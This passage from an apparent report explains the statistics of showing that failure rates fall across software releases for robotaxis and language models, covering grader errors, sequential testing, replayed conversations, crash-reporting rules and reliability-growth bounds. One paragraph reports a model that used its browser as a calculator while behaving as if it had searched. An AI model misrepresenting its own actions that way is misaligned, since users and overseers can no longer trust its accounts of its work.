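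Restarting the count at each release avoids this lag, and it works well here. If the releases were equally safe, a split of 10 to 1 or better would occur 0.6% of the time. But developers often replace software much sooner. If each release drove only 10 million miles, it would average 1 failure at the old rate, and 37% of releases would have none even if nothing had improved, so nobody could judge a release by its own count.

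Pooling data from ten of these short releases again provides enough evidence, but only about their average failure rate. One failure in 100 million miles could mean that all ten were much safer than before, or that nine were nearly perfect and the latest fails as often as the original.

Waymo defends pooling miles from different versions partly on the grounds that most of its miles are recent, because its fleet has grown so much. It adds that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers, but those researchers want to know whether the technology works, not whether one version improves on another. Waymo also says more mileage will allow it to study shorter periods.

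An assessor can also discount the old evidence. Counting each old mile and failure as a fifth of a new one gives 3 failures in 120 million miles, or 2.5 per 100 million. The right discount depends on how much the software changed, which sceptics and developers dispute and the counts can't settle. A reasonable compromise is to pool releases between major changes, provided the developer defines a major change before seeing the failures.

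### Errors in detecting failures

Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they use an automated grader, usually another language model, to flag the failures. A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real failures, and it flags some harmless conversations. If θ is the true failure rate, r is the share of failures the grader catches and f is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, then

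observed rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose a new model reduces failures from 1 in a million conversations to 1 in ten million. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations.

| In 10 million conversations | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 1 |
| Real failures flagged | 9 | 0.9 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
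| All flags | 1,009 | about 1,001 |

A tenfold improvement in the model reduces the number of flags by less than 1%. Detecting a difference this small with 80% power would take about 1.9 billion conversations per model, compared with a little over 9 million if the grader made no mistakes.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. When 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. The team therefore concentrates more on reducing false flags than on catching every violation.

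#### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

This correction works well when failures are common. When failures are very rare, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in f makes the result useless. The new failure rate is 1 in 10 million, and measuring f to within that amount would require checking the grader on about 10 billion conversations known to be harmless. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, calls the corrected count meaningless at a true rate near 1 in 1,000 unless the grader makes almost no false flags. The paper applies the correction only to reports that an initial search has picked out, 78% of which are real cases.

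The correction may also not be valid for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of measured error rates for several models assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. That assumption could easily be false for a new model that writes in a different style.

#### Human review of flagged cases

A better remedy is for people to read every flagged conversation. In the example, reviewers would read about 2,000 conversations instead of 20 million, discard the false flags and find about 9 real failures from the old model and 1 from the new one. The comparison then needs just over 10 million conversations per model, nearly as few as with a perfect grader.

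The reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed only 1 in 200 of the harmless flags, they would add about 5 false failures to each count. The counts would then be 14 and 6, and the tenfold improvement would look like a 2.4-fold improvement.

Reviewing flags also can't recover the failures that the grader missed. These misses don't affect the improvement factor if the grader misses the same share of both models' failures. But if it caught 90% of the old model's failures and only 30% of the new model's, perhaps because the new ones were subtler, failures would appear three times rarer even if the true rate hadn't changed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a flagged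 rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked a separate sample.

A random sample of unflagged conversations would almost never contain a missed failure when failures are this rare. The practical check is to run the grader on known failures from both models, although these may be the easiest failures to recognise.

The grader may also change between the two counts. Dobi and colleagues try to keep it on a fixed version, retest it on examples labelled by experts, and sometimes regrade old content when a policy changes. In many of their policy areas, day-to-day changes in the results come more from the grader's decisions and the mix of topics than from chance in the sample. Crash counts have the same problem when the law changes which crashes a company must report.

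### Fixes that follow bad runs

Developers tend to repair or replace a system after it has failed unusually often. A run of failures like that is usually partly bad luck, which probably won't repeat, so failures tend to become rarer afterwards whether or not the change helped. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a release averages 2 crashes per 100 million miles, and the developer replaces it after any stretch of 100 million miles with 5 or more crashes. About 5% of stretches have that many by chance, and they average 5.4 crashes. If the replacement is no better, the next 100 million miles will still average 2, so the average count will fall by 63%. The usual one-sided test will wrongly indicate an improvement in 16% of these cases instead of 5%.

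The drop from 5 crashes to none in the report's opening example is significant at the one-sided 5% level only if the 5 crashes were not the reason for the new release.

The developer can leave the bad run out of the comparison and use the old release's earlier record. That removes the bias if the bad run was only luck. But if the bad run had a real cause, such as a change in the streets or a failing sensor, the earlier record would make the old release look safer than it had become.

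Choosing when a clean record starts has a similar effect. If 20 failures fall at random over 200 million miles, the longest stretch between two of them averages about 35 million miles. The overall rate predicts 3.5 failures over that distance, so by the rule of three the clean stretch looks like a significant improvement. A developer who starts counting just after one failure and stops just before the next can therefore report an improvement that is due only to chance.

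### Checking the results repeatedly

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false claim. Suppose two equally safe releases run side by side, and a tester applies the one-sided 5% test after every failure. The tester will wrongly announce an improvement within the first 20 failures about 10% of the time. Lindon and Malek (2020) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that with no limit on the number of checks, a false announcement eventually becomes certain.

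They describe a sequential test, meaning one that stays valid however often the tester looks. For two releases with equal exposure, let x be the number of old failures so far and y the number of new ones. In its simplest form, the tester calculates

E = 2^(x + y) × x! × y! / (x + y + 1)!

and announces a difference once E reaches 20. E compares how well two explanations fit the counts. One is that each failure is equally likely to come from either release. The other is that the old release's share could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand.

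E starts at 1. Each failure of the old release multiplies it by 2(x + 1) / (x + y + 2), and each failure of the new one multiplies it by 2(y + 1) / (x + y + 2). If the releases are equally safe, the next failure is equally likely to come from either, so the average multiplier is 1. E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever holding £20 is at most 1 in 20. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% no matter how often the counts are checked, even if the checks weren't planned.

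With 7 old failures and no new ones, E is 16, and with 8 it is 28. The tester therefore needs 8 failures to 0, whereas an ordinary two-sided test carried out once needs 6 to 0. If the new release has failed once, the old one must have failed 11 times, because 10 to 1 gives an E of only 15.5.

If the releases are the same, E may never reach 20, so the test could run indefinitely. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) adds a rule for stopping related tests once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

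### Replaying the same cases on both releases

Running both releases on identical cases removes differences in users, streets and timing. Williams and colleagues did this with language models. They replayed the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an OpenAI model that was not yet released write the next reply, and graded the replies. In 13 instances, the rate of a kind of disallowed content later changed by at least half in actual use. The replays had correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts.

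The replays were less successful at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They had smaller errors than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

The largest error concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The replays gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. The previous model's rate in real use had been 11.0, so comparing that figure with the replays would have suggested a more than sixfold fall, when the rate actually tripled. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the real service. A developer should therefore replay both models and compare the two replayed rates.

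Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of coding agents' tools. Giving that model the original files and records of earlier responses made the imitation good enough that a language model could not reliably tell it from a real session.

Replaying the same cases through each model makes the comparison fairer, but the sample may still be too small to catch rare failures. OpenAI ran five of its models on the same 100,000 or so public conversations. By the rule of three, a sample of that size could easily miss any failure rarer than about 3 in 100,000.

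### Running both releases side by side

A developer can also keep the old release in service and assign users or cars to the two releases at random. Both releases then run under the same mix of conditions, over the same period and with the same reporting rules. Regression to the mean isn't a problem, because the developer compares the new release's failures with the old release's current failures instead of with the bad run that prompted the change. The sequential test suits this design because it remains valid when failure rates rise and fall during the day, as long as they change in the same proportion for both releases.

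Software companies already do this when they give a new version to some users first. Lindon and Malek describe a streaming company that tested a new version by counting how often videos started successfully. In less than a second, the test detected a fault that affected about 60% of devices, and the company withdrew the version.

They also recommend checking that each version received its intended share of users. If a developer meant to split a million users equally between two versions and one has 505,000, the imbalance is far too large to be due to chance. The assignment or the data processing has probably gone wrong, and the failure counts may be wrong too.

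Running the old and new releases side by side is practical for common failures but not for the worst ones, which take much longer to compare. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each release would have to drive about 14 million miles to show that the new one was safer at all, even if it was really ten times safer. The fleet could drive that in about seven weeks. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the same comparison would take about 830 million miles with each release, or around eight years at the current pace. Waymo would also have to keep half its cars on software it believed was more dangerous.

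A random split doesn't correct for a grader that misses more of one release's failures than the other's, so people still have to check the grader on both releases.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The result of a comparison can depend on choices such as the mix of conditions, the starting date, which releases to pool and which grader to use. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the failures can unintentionally bias the result towards showing an improvement. Publishing the choices beforehand limits this bias and lets outsiders see any later changes.

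Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, along with their categories, statistical tests and measurement period, which was 7 to 21 days after launch. They improved their replay software after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They later found two mistakes in their inputs, both of which had made their method look better than it was.

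In the comparison with forecasts based on difficult prompts, the p-value was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers say the last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Without the registration, readers would probably have seen only the 0.047 and taken it for an ordinary significant result.

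## Whether regulation and shared standards lower failure rates

A developer that plans its analysis in advance still chooses its own definitions, and another developer may choose different ones. Regulators and standards bodies can require everyone to count failures the same way. They can also share one company's lessons from a failure with others and keep unsafe systems out of use. Showing that rules do these things is much easier than showing that the rules lower failure rates.

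### Crash reporting in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). For driverless systems, the order covers crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

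Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any damage. The monthly report now covers crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and crashes with less damage only if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), NHTSA's chief counsel said the change would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process".

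The new reporting thresholds are closer to those for human drivers, but they make earlier and later crash counts harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the crashes in their sample. If the new thresholds had excluded all of those crashes, the count would have fallen by a factor of 4.6 even if the cars had not changed.

The reporting change may also affect injury counts. If someone complains of pain after a minor collision but doesn't go to hospital, the injury alone no longer makes the crash reportable. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors, so probably few injury crashes cause less than $1,000 of damage. Any that do could make Waymo's recent record look slightly better than its earlier one.

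Outsiders also can't reliably compare releases using the reports. Companies must state the version of their automation, but they can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, along with the description of the crash and whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions.

### Missing mileage and the proposed reforms

Because no national rule requires companies to report mileage, their crash counts are hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues found 10 crashes serious enough to report among the cars of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, though some of the cars may have had a human supervisor. Human drivers in the cities they studied had 4.06 such crashes per million miles. Zoox's crash rate would be about 2.5 times the human rate if its cars had driven 1 million miles, but only a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million.

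A reporting rule needs to count the right event as well as the miles driven. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their test miles and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automation stopped driving or a safety driver took over. Lin and colleagues point out that the state never meant these reports to rank companies, which chose their own routes and testing strategies. A company could lower its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

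Teoh and colleagues propose several changes to the federal system.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| One crash can have several records | Identify the most complete and recent record, and give each crash a single number |
| Companies redact crash descriptions, sometimes entirely | Give more guidance on redaction and ban complete redaction |
| Terms such as "minor damage" are vague | Use standard codes for damage and type of crash |
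| It is unclear who was driving at impact | Record this, and distinguish remote driving from remote assistance |
| Injury categories differ from those in police records | Use the police scale |
| There is no mileage | Require mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles separate |

The last change matters most. The others would save researchers from reading every crash description, a practice Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable. A similar study covering six more months had nearly 50% more incidents to review. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as driverless services expand.

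With these changes, outsiders could calculate crash rates by company, city and month. To compare software releases, they would also need companies to report mileage by release and disclose which release was involved in each crash.

Better data would show whether failure rates had fallen, but would not necessarily lower them. Publishing a failure rate does give a company a reason to improve it. However, Waymo's good record is weak evidence that publishing lowers failure rates, because companies with good records have more reason to publish.

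### The RAVE checklist

Even with complete data, researchers can reach different answers by making different choices. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Its authors came from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities, so they included both developers and some of the people who check developers' claims.

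They mainly recommend making crashes and exposure comparable. Researchers can do this by keeping only the crashes that both sources record reliably, such as those that deploy an airbag, or by adjusting for unreported crashes. Where a bias remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the driverless cars look worse. They should also describe the deployment they are studying and be cautious when drawing conclusions about severe crashes from mild ones.

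Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one driverless system goes 1 million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for its benchmark, and another goes 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The checklist would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering method without readers noticing. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, and its recommendations are voluntary. Waymo has published an assessment of how well its own methods follow them.

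Waymo adds that the checklist is being developed into an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began a project on the same subject in January 2026, according to *Road vehicles*, a page from Germany's standards body, DIN. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* is still a working draft. It covers crashes after deployment but excludes near-collisions and simulation, so it will not provide a common method for these faster kinds of evidence.

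### Shared fixes in aviation

When a company repairs its own system after a failure, other companies may still have the same fault. Suppose five companies each drive 50 million miles a year, and their systems share a fault that causes a serious crash once in 100 million miles on average. If each company repairs the fault only after its own first crash, there will be five crashes, each after an average of two years. The first of the five will come after about five months on average, and sharing what was learned from it can prevent the other four.

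This depends on the companies' systems having similar faults. They probably often will, since the students who wrote the 27 programs from 1986 worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

Aviation has shared lessons in this way for decades. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must arrange an investigation to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then order every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair.

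Since 1976 NASA has also collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes that did not cause an accident. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The reports are useful for finding hazards, but they can't provide a failure rate, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of mistakes people report.

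The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the American government and the airline industry, set out in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% within ten years. The team studied past accidents, estimated how well each possible change would have prevented them, and adopted the most promising changes. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83%, or a factor of about six, between 1998 and 2008.

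The figure compares the risk before and after, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed. The FAA credits the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Fatal airline accidents are also rare enough for chance to affect the figure. If accidents fell sixfold, from 12 in one period to 2 in another with the same number of flights, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement factor would run from 1.3 to 55.

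Aviation's record is consistent with a large effect from shared fixes but does not measure that effect. Sharing fixes may work less well for driverless cars. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so one repair can serve them all, but each driverless-car company has its own software. A company can tell its competitors which situation caused a crash so they can test their own systems in it, but they must find their own repairs.

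### What vehicle safety standards achieved

Car safety standards have a longer statistical record. In a 2015 study for NHTSA, Kahane estimated that safety technologies such as seat belts, airbags and stronger car bodies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, and he attributed more than half of these to seat belts. He started with actual deaths and used earlier estimates of each technology's effectiveness to calculate how many more people would have died without it.

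This estimate covers the effect of the technologies, which is larger than the effect of the standards. Kahane included equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it and improvements that no standard ever required.

Researchers can measure a technology's effect by comparing similar cars with and without it. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study in which cars with both collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 50% less often than the same models without them. To find the effect of a rule, researchers must also know how many cars would have had the equipment anyway. If the equipment halves these crashes and 70% of new cars would have had it without a rule, the crash rate for new cars would be 65% of the rate with no equipment. A rule that puts the equipment in every new car would lower this to 50%, preventing 23% of the crashes that would have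 happened without the rule.

People may also drive less carefully when their cars protect them better. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the American safety standards of the 1960s to predict how many people would have died without them, and found no overall reduction in deaths. He argued that the standards protected people in cars but led drivers to take more risks, which harmed pedestrians.

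His result depended on extrapolating the trend from the years before the standards. Cohen and Einav (2003) had a better comparison, because American states passed seat belt laws at different times. They found that seat belt use reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded by taking more risks. The response probably varies with the equipment, since better brakes let a driver go faster and still stop in time, while a seat belt helps only in a crash.

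A driverless car has no driver to become careless, but its operator could respond similarly by using a safer release on harder streets or in worse weather.

### Conditions for putting a system on the road

Rules can also lower failure rates by excluding bad systems. Suppose two companies drive equal distances, one with 4 crashes per million miles and the other with 1. If a regulator stops the first company, the industry's rate falls from 2.5 to 1, although neither system has improved. The public is safer as long as the first company's passengers switch to a safer way to travel.

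Regulators could use a maximum failure rate to decide which systems to exclude, but most of the main rules don't contain one.

| Rules | Required level of safety | Numerical failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | None |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers | None |
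| US federal vehicle standards | Requirements for brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment | None for driving |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | 1 death in 10 million hours, as an indication |

In January 2026, a UN working group also approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving. The draft relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring in service.

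The EU's figure is a suggestion, and manufacturers may use another measure. If cars average 25 miles per hour, the figure is about 2.7 times lower than the human death rate in the RAND study. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. Waymo's cars have driven a little over a third of that distance, so no new company could show that it meets the figure by counting deaths before it enters the market.

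Britain's test is also hard to check by counting because it is hard to know how often the drivers it describes crash. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a similar standard, an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. But the company says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The British government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The Act also requires it to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and lets it appoint inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, as in aviation.

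#### American rules in 2026

The American rules are changing quickly. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight equipment standards, including those for mirrors, windscreen wipers and brakes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the exemption covers up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The law required the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA kept the power to set and update the conditions under which the cars may operate.

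NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the country's first performance standards for driverless vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The agency says it wants to identify the driving skills a system should have and test them. According to an agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget, the tests must be objective and repeatable, and NHTSA will also identify ways to predict and track safety outcomes.

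Such tests could exclude systems with common and obvious faults, but no practical number of them would show that severe failures are very rare.

In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The programme might have produced more evidence. A month after the withdrawal, the transportation secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

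For now, American regulators mostly deal with unsafe behaviour after cars are on the road. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A regulator can act on such faults without estimating a failure rate, because a car that repeatedly fails to stop for school buses clearly needs fixing. A recall probably makes that particular failure rarer, but its effect on the overall injury rate is much harder to detect if the fault had caused few injuries.

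### Other explanations for falling failure rates

Waymo achieved large reductions in crashes relative to human drivers without any federal standard for how its software should drive. Companies have other reasons to avoid crashes. After a crash, a company may have to pay victims and higher insurance premiums, and it may lose customers to competitors. A single crash can also lead to the closure of a whole programme, as Teoh and colleagues note happened at Uber and Cruise.

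Waymo and Cruise operated in San Francisco under the same rules, but Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile, so the rules can't explain the difference. The rules may still have made both companies' cars safer, since NHTSA could order recalls and California could suspend the companies' permits.

#### Comparing places with and without a rule

To measure a rule's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in places that didn't. Suppose the crash rate falls from 4 to 2 per million miles in states with a new rule and from 4 to 3 in states without one. The rate fell by a factor of 2 with the rule and 1.33 without it, so the improvement factor due to the rule is 2 / 1.33, or 1.5.

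This calculation assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have improved by the same factor. It also compares four crash counts, all of them subject to chance. If each rate comes from 10 million miles, the counts are 40, 20, 40 and 30. The standard error of the logarithm of the factor is approximately

√(1/40 + 1/20 + 1/40 + 1/30) = 0.37

This gives a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 3.1, so 130 crashes aren't enough to show that the rule had any effect. At the same rates, each group would need about 32 million miles in each period for the result to be just significant. For crashes a hundred times rarer, each group would need about 3.2 billion.

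A law that requires more crash reporting will increase the number of reported crashes even if cars become safer. Researchers therefore have to measure the law's effect on safety with data that it doesn't change, such as insurance claims or police records that officers keep the same way before and after it takes effect.

Because state laws in the United States differ, researchers could in principle compare failure rates across states to see whether regulation lowers them. This is difficult in practice because one company drives most of the known driverless miles and chooses where to operate. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but if it replaced the state laws, researchers would lose the legal differences they need for these comparisons.

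#### The cost of delay

A rule can make a system safer and still increase the number of deaths if it keeps the system off the road for too long. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. Suppose a driverless service would replace a billion miles of human driving a year for ten years, with 5 fatal crashes per billion miles, or 50 in total. If a rule delays the service by a year, human drivers would have 22 fatal crashes in that year, so the service's rate over the remaining nine years would have to be 38% lower, at 3.1, to keep the total at 50.

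If the system would instead have had 15 fatal crashes per billion miles, the rule needs to make it only about 5% safer. Delay therefore does the most harm when a system is already very safe, but nobody can measure its death rate well enough before it enters service to know whether it is that safe.

The calculation also assumes that every driverless mile replaces a human one. Teoh and colleagues point out that added traffic from robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their benefit to the public. A limited launch, in which regulators let a company expand as its record grows, reduces the harm from delay and limits the harm if the system is worse than expected.

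### Incident reporting for general-purpose AI

Laws on general-purpose AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots and agents, have begun to require incident reports too. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

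These laws deal with severe events, such as a death caused by a loss of control over a model. They may help governments respond and warn other developers. They don't require developers to report the number of conversations or tasks alongside the incidents, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports. California also doesn't require an independent audit that might supply that number.

Missing exposure figures could be even more misleading for AI models than for cars, because a model's use can grow very quickly. Suppose a developer reports 2 incidents one year and 4 the next. The failure rate has doubled if its agents carried out the same number of tasks each year, but it has fallen by a factor of ten if tasks grew from 1 billion to 20 billion. The developer could publish the number of tasks without revealing anything about individual users, and a regulator could require separate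 figures for each release.

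## How fast failure rates can fall

Even with exposure figures for every release, a regulator would often learn of an improvement long after it happened. A repair can lower a system's true failure rate immediately, but showing that the rate has fallen takes exposure, which builds up only as people use the system.

### A bound on the faults that remain

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and remove faults during testing or use. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how high the failure rate could be after a given amount of use.

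Suppose a fault causes r failures per million miles, and the developer repairs it the first time it causes one. By the Poisson formula, the fault gets through T million miles unnoticed with probability e^(−rT). It adds to the later failure rate only if it has survived, so its average contribution after T million miles is

r × e^(−rT)

A frequent fault contributes almost nothing, because the developer has almost certainly found it. A very rare fault also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to r, which is e^(−rT) × (1 − rT), to zero. This gives r = 1/T, and the contribution is then 1/(eT). If the system started with N faults, its average failure rate after T million miles is therefore at most

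N/(eT)

The table shows the average contribution of four faults, in failures per million miles.

| Fault's own rate | After 1 million miles | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per million miles | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 |
| Bound for any one fault | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.0037 |

In the worst case, a tenfold fall in the failure rate takes ten times as much exposure. The combined rate of the four faults falls in much the same way, from 0.47 after 1 million miles to 0.046 after 10 million and 0.0037 after 100 million. These rates are averages over many possible histories. In any single history, the rate stays level until somebody finds a fault, then drops.

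Computing the bound requires the number of faults at the start but no record of failures. Suppose Waymo's software had begun with 8 faults that could kill someone, and the company had repaired each one after the first death it caused. After 271.3 million miles, the bound would be 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in the RAND study. With 8 faults the bound is 2.9/T, close to the 3/T that the rule of three gives when there have been no failures. But N/(eT) limits only an average, while the rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound.

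The true rate is usually lower than the bound, because a system reaches the bound only if every fault has a rate of 1/T. If the fault rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the true rate is about 4.2 times lower. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic bound from earlier evidence that the logarithms of fault rates follow a bell curve.

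The 1996 bound has been compared with several sets of data. In one experiment, three programs for the same task had 31 faults between them, and most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because a repair had introduced a new fault, but this had little effect on later growth in reliability. In telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum the bound implied, then shortened again, apparently because new exchanges used the software differently. A refined version of the method, which also uses the initial failure rate, predicted to within a factor of three the fall from about one failure a day to about one a year.

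These checks were easier than a real forecast. For the three programs, Bishop and Bloomfield used the number of faults that testers had eventually found, and for the other systems they assumed that the total was 1.5 times the number of known faults. A developer would have to estimate the total in advance. For ordinary software, this can be done from the length of the code, but a neural network has no comparable measure.

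### Whether retraining meets the assumptions

The bound assumes that operating conditions stay the same, that the developer removes each fault after its first failure, and that a repair doesn't change the rest of the system. Learned systems don't fully meet any of these assumptions.

A fault is hard to remove after its first failure when nobody can trace it to a place in the software. If a fault has to cause d failures before the developer can remove it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). A developer who needs ten examples of a mistake to train it away therefore needs ten times the exposure to reach the same bound.

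When a company enters a new city, it has no exposure to faults that matter only there. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump then and fall again afterward. In their simplest case, the faults and the exposure are divided equally among several separate uses of a system. Once people have tried every use, the bound is the same as if there had been only one.

Faulty repairs are a more serious problem, because developers may retrain a learned system every few weeks and each retraining can change its behaviour everywhere. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that faulty repairs matter little in the long run, since a fault introduced at exposure c contributes at most 1/(e(T − c)), which is close to 1/(eT) once T is much larger than c. Their argument is reasonable for an occasional bad repair, but less so for frequent retraining.

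Suppose each release drives 10 million miles, and retraining replaces a random tenth of the original N faults, found or not, with new ones. At the end of any release, some faults have been present for only 10 million miles, others for 20 million, and so on. However far the fleet drives, the sum of their bounds levels off at the value it would have after about 39 million miles without replacement. If retraining replaced only 1% of the faults, the sum would level off at the value for about 215 million miles. If it replaced all of them, the miles driven by earlier releases would not lower the sum at all.

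Developers can reduce this turnover by rerunning old failures on each new release, which catches returning faults but not new ones. A conventionally written safety monitor that stays the same between releases fits the assumptions much better than the network it checks.

It is also unclear what N means for a neural network. If the network's mistakes come from an enormous number of unusual situations, each almost never repeated, fixing them one at a time barely changes the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield note that in the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would make no difference. Retraining may do better if a single example corrects the network's behavior in many similar situations.

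### Rare faults and the Duane power law

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied the company's many rarely triggered software faults. He found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a small number of high-rate faults that showed up early. Repairs also introduced new errors. He concluded that, for most faults found after code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical user would do better to install a repair only after encountering the problem.

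The four faults in the table show why progress slows. Together they initially cause 11.11 failures per million miles. The most frequent one takes about 100,000 miles to find, and removing it lowers the rate by 90%. The rarest takes about 100 million miles to find, and removing it lowers the rate by less than 0.1% of its original value. But the rarest fault may still be worth removing if its failures are the fatal ones.

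Machinery often improves even more slowly than the bound allows. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of several kinds of equipment against their operating time. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to

total failures / T = K × T^(−α)

where K is the failure rate over the first unit of exposure and α measures the speed of growth. Differentiating the total gives the current failure rate, (1 − α) × K × T^(−α). Engineers still use this power law, and *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British military guide, covers how to plan and monitor a test programme with it.

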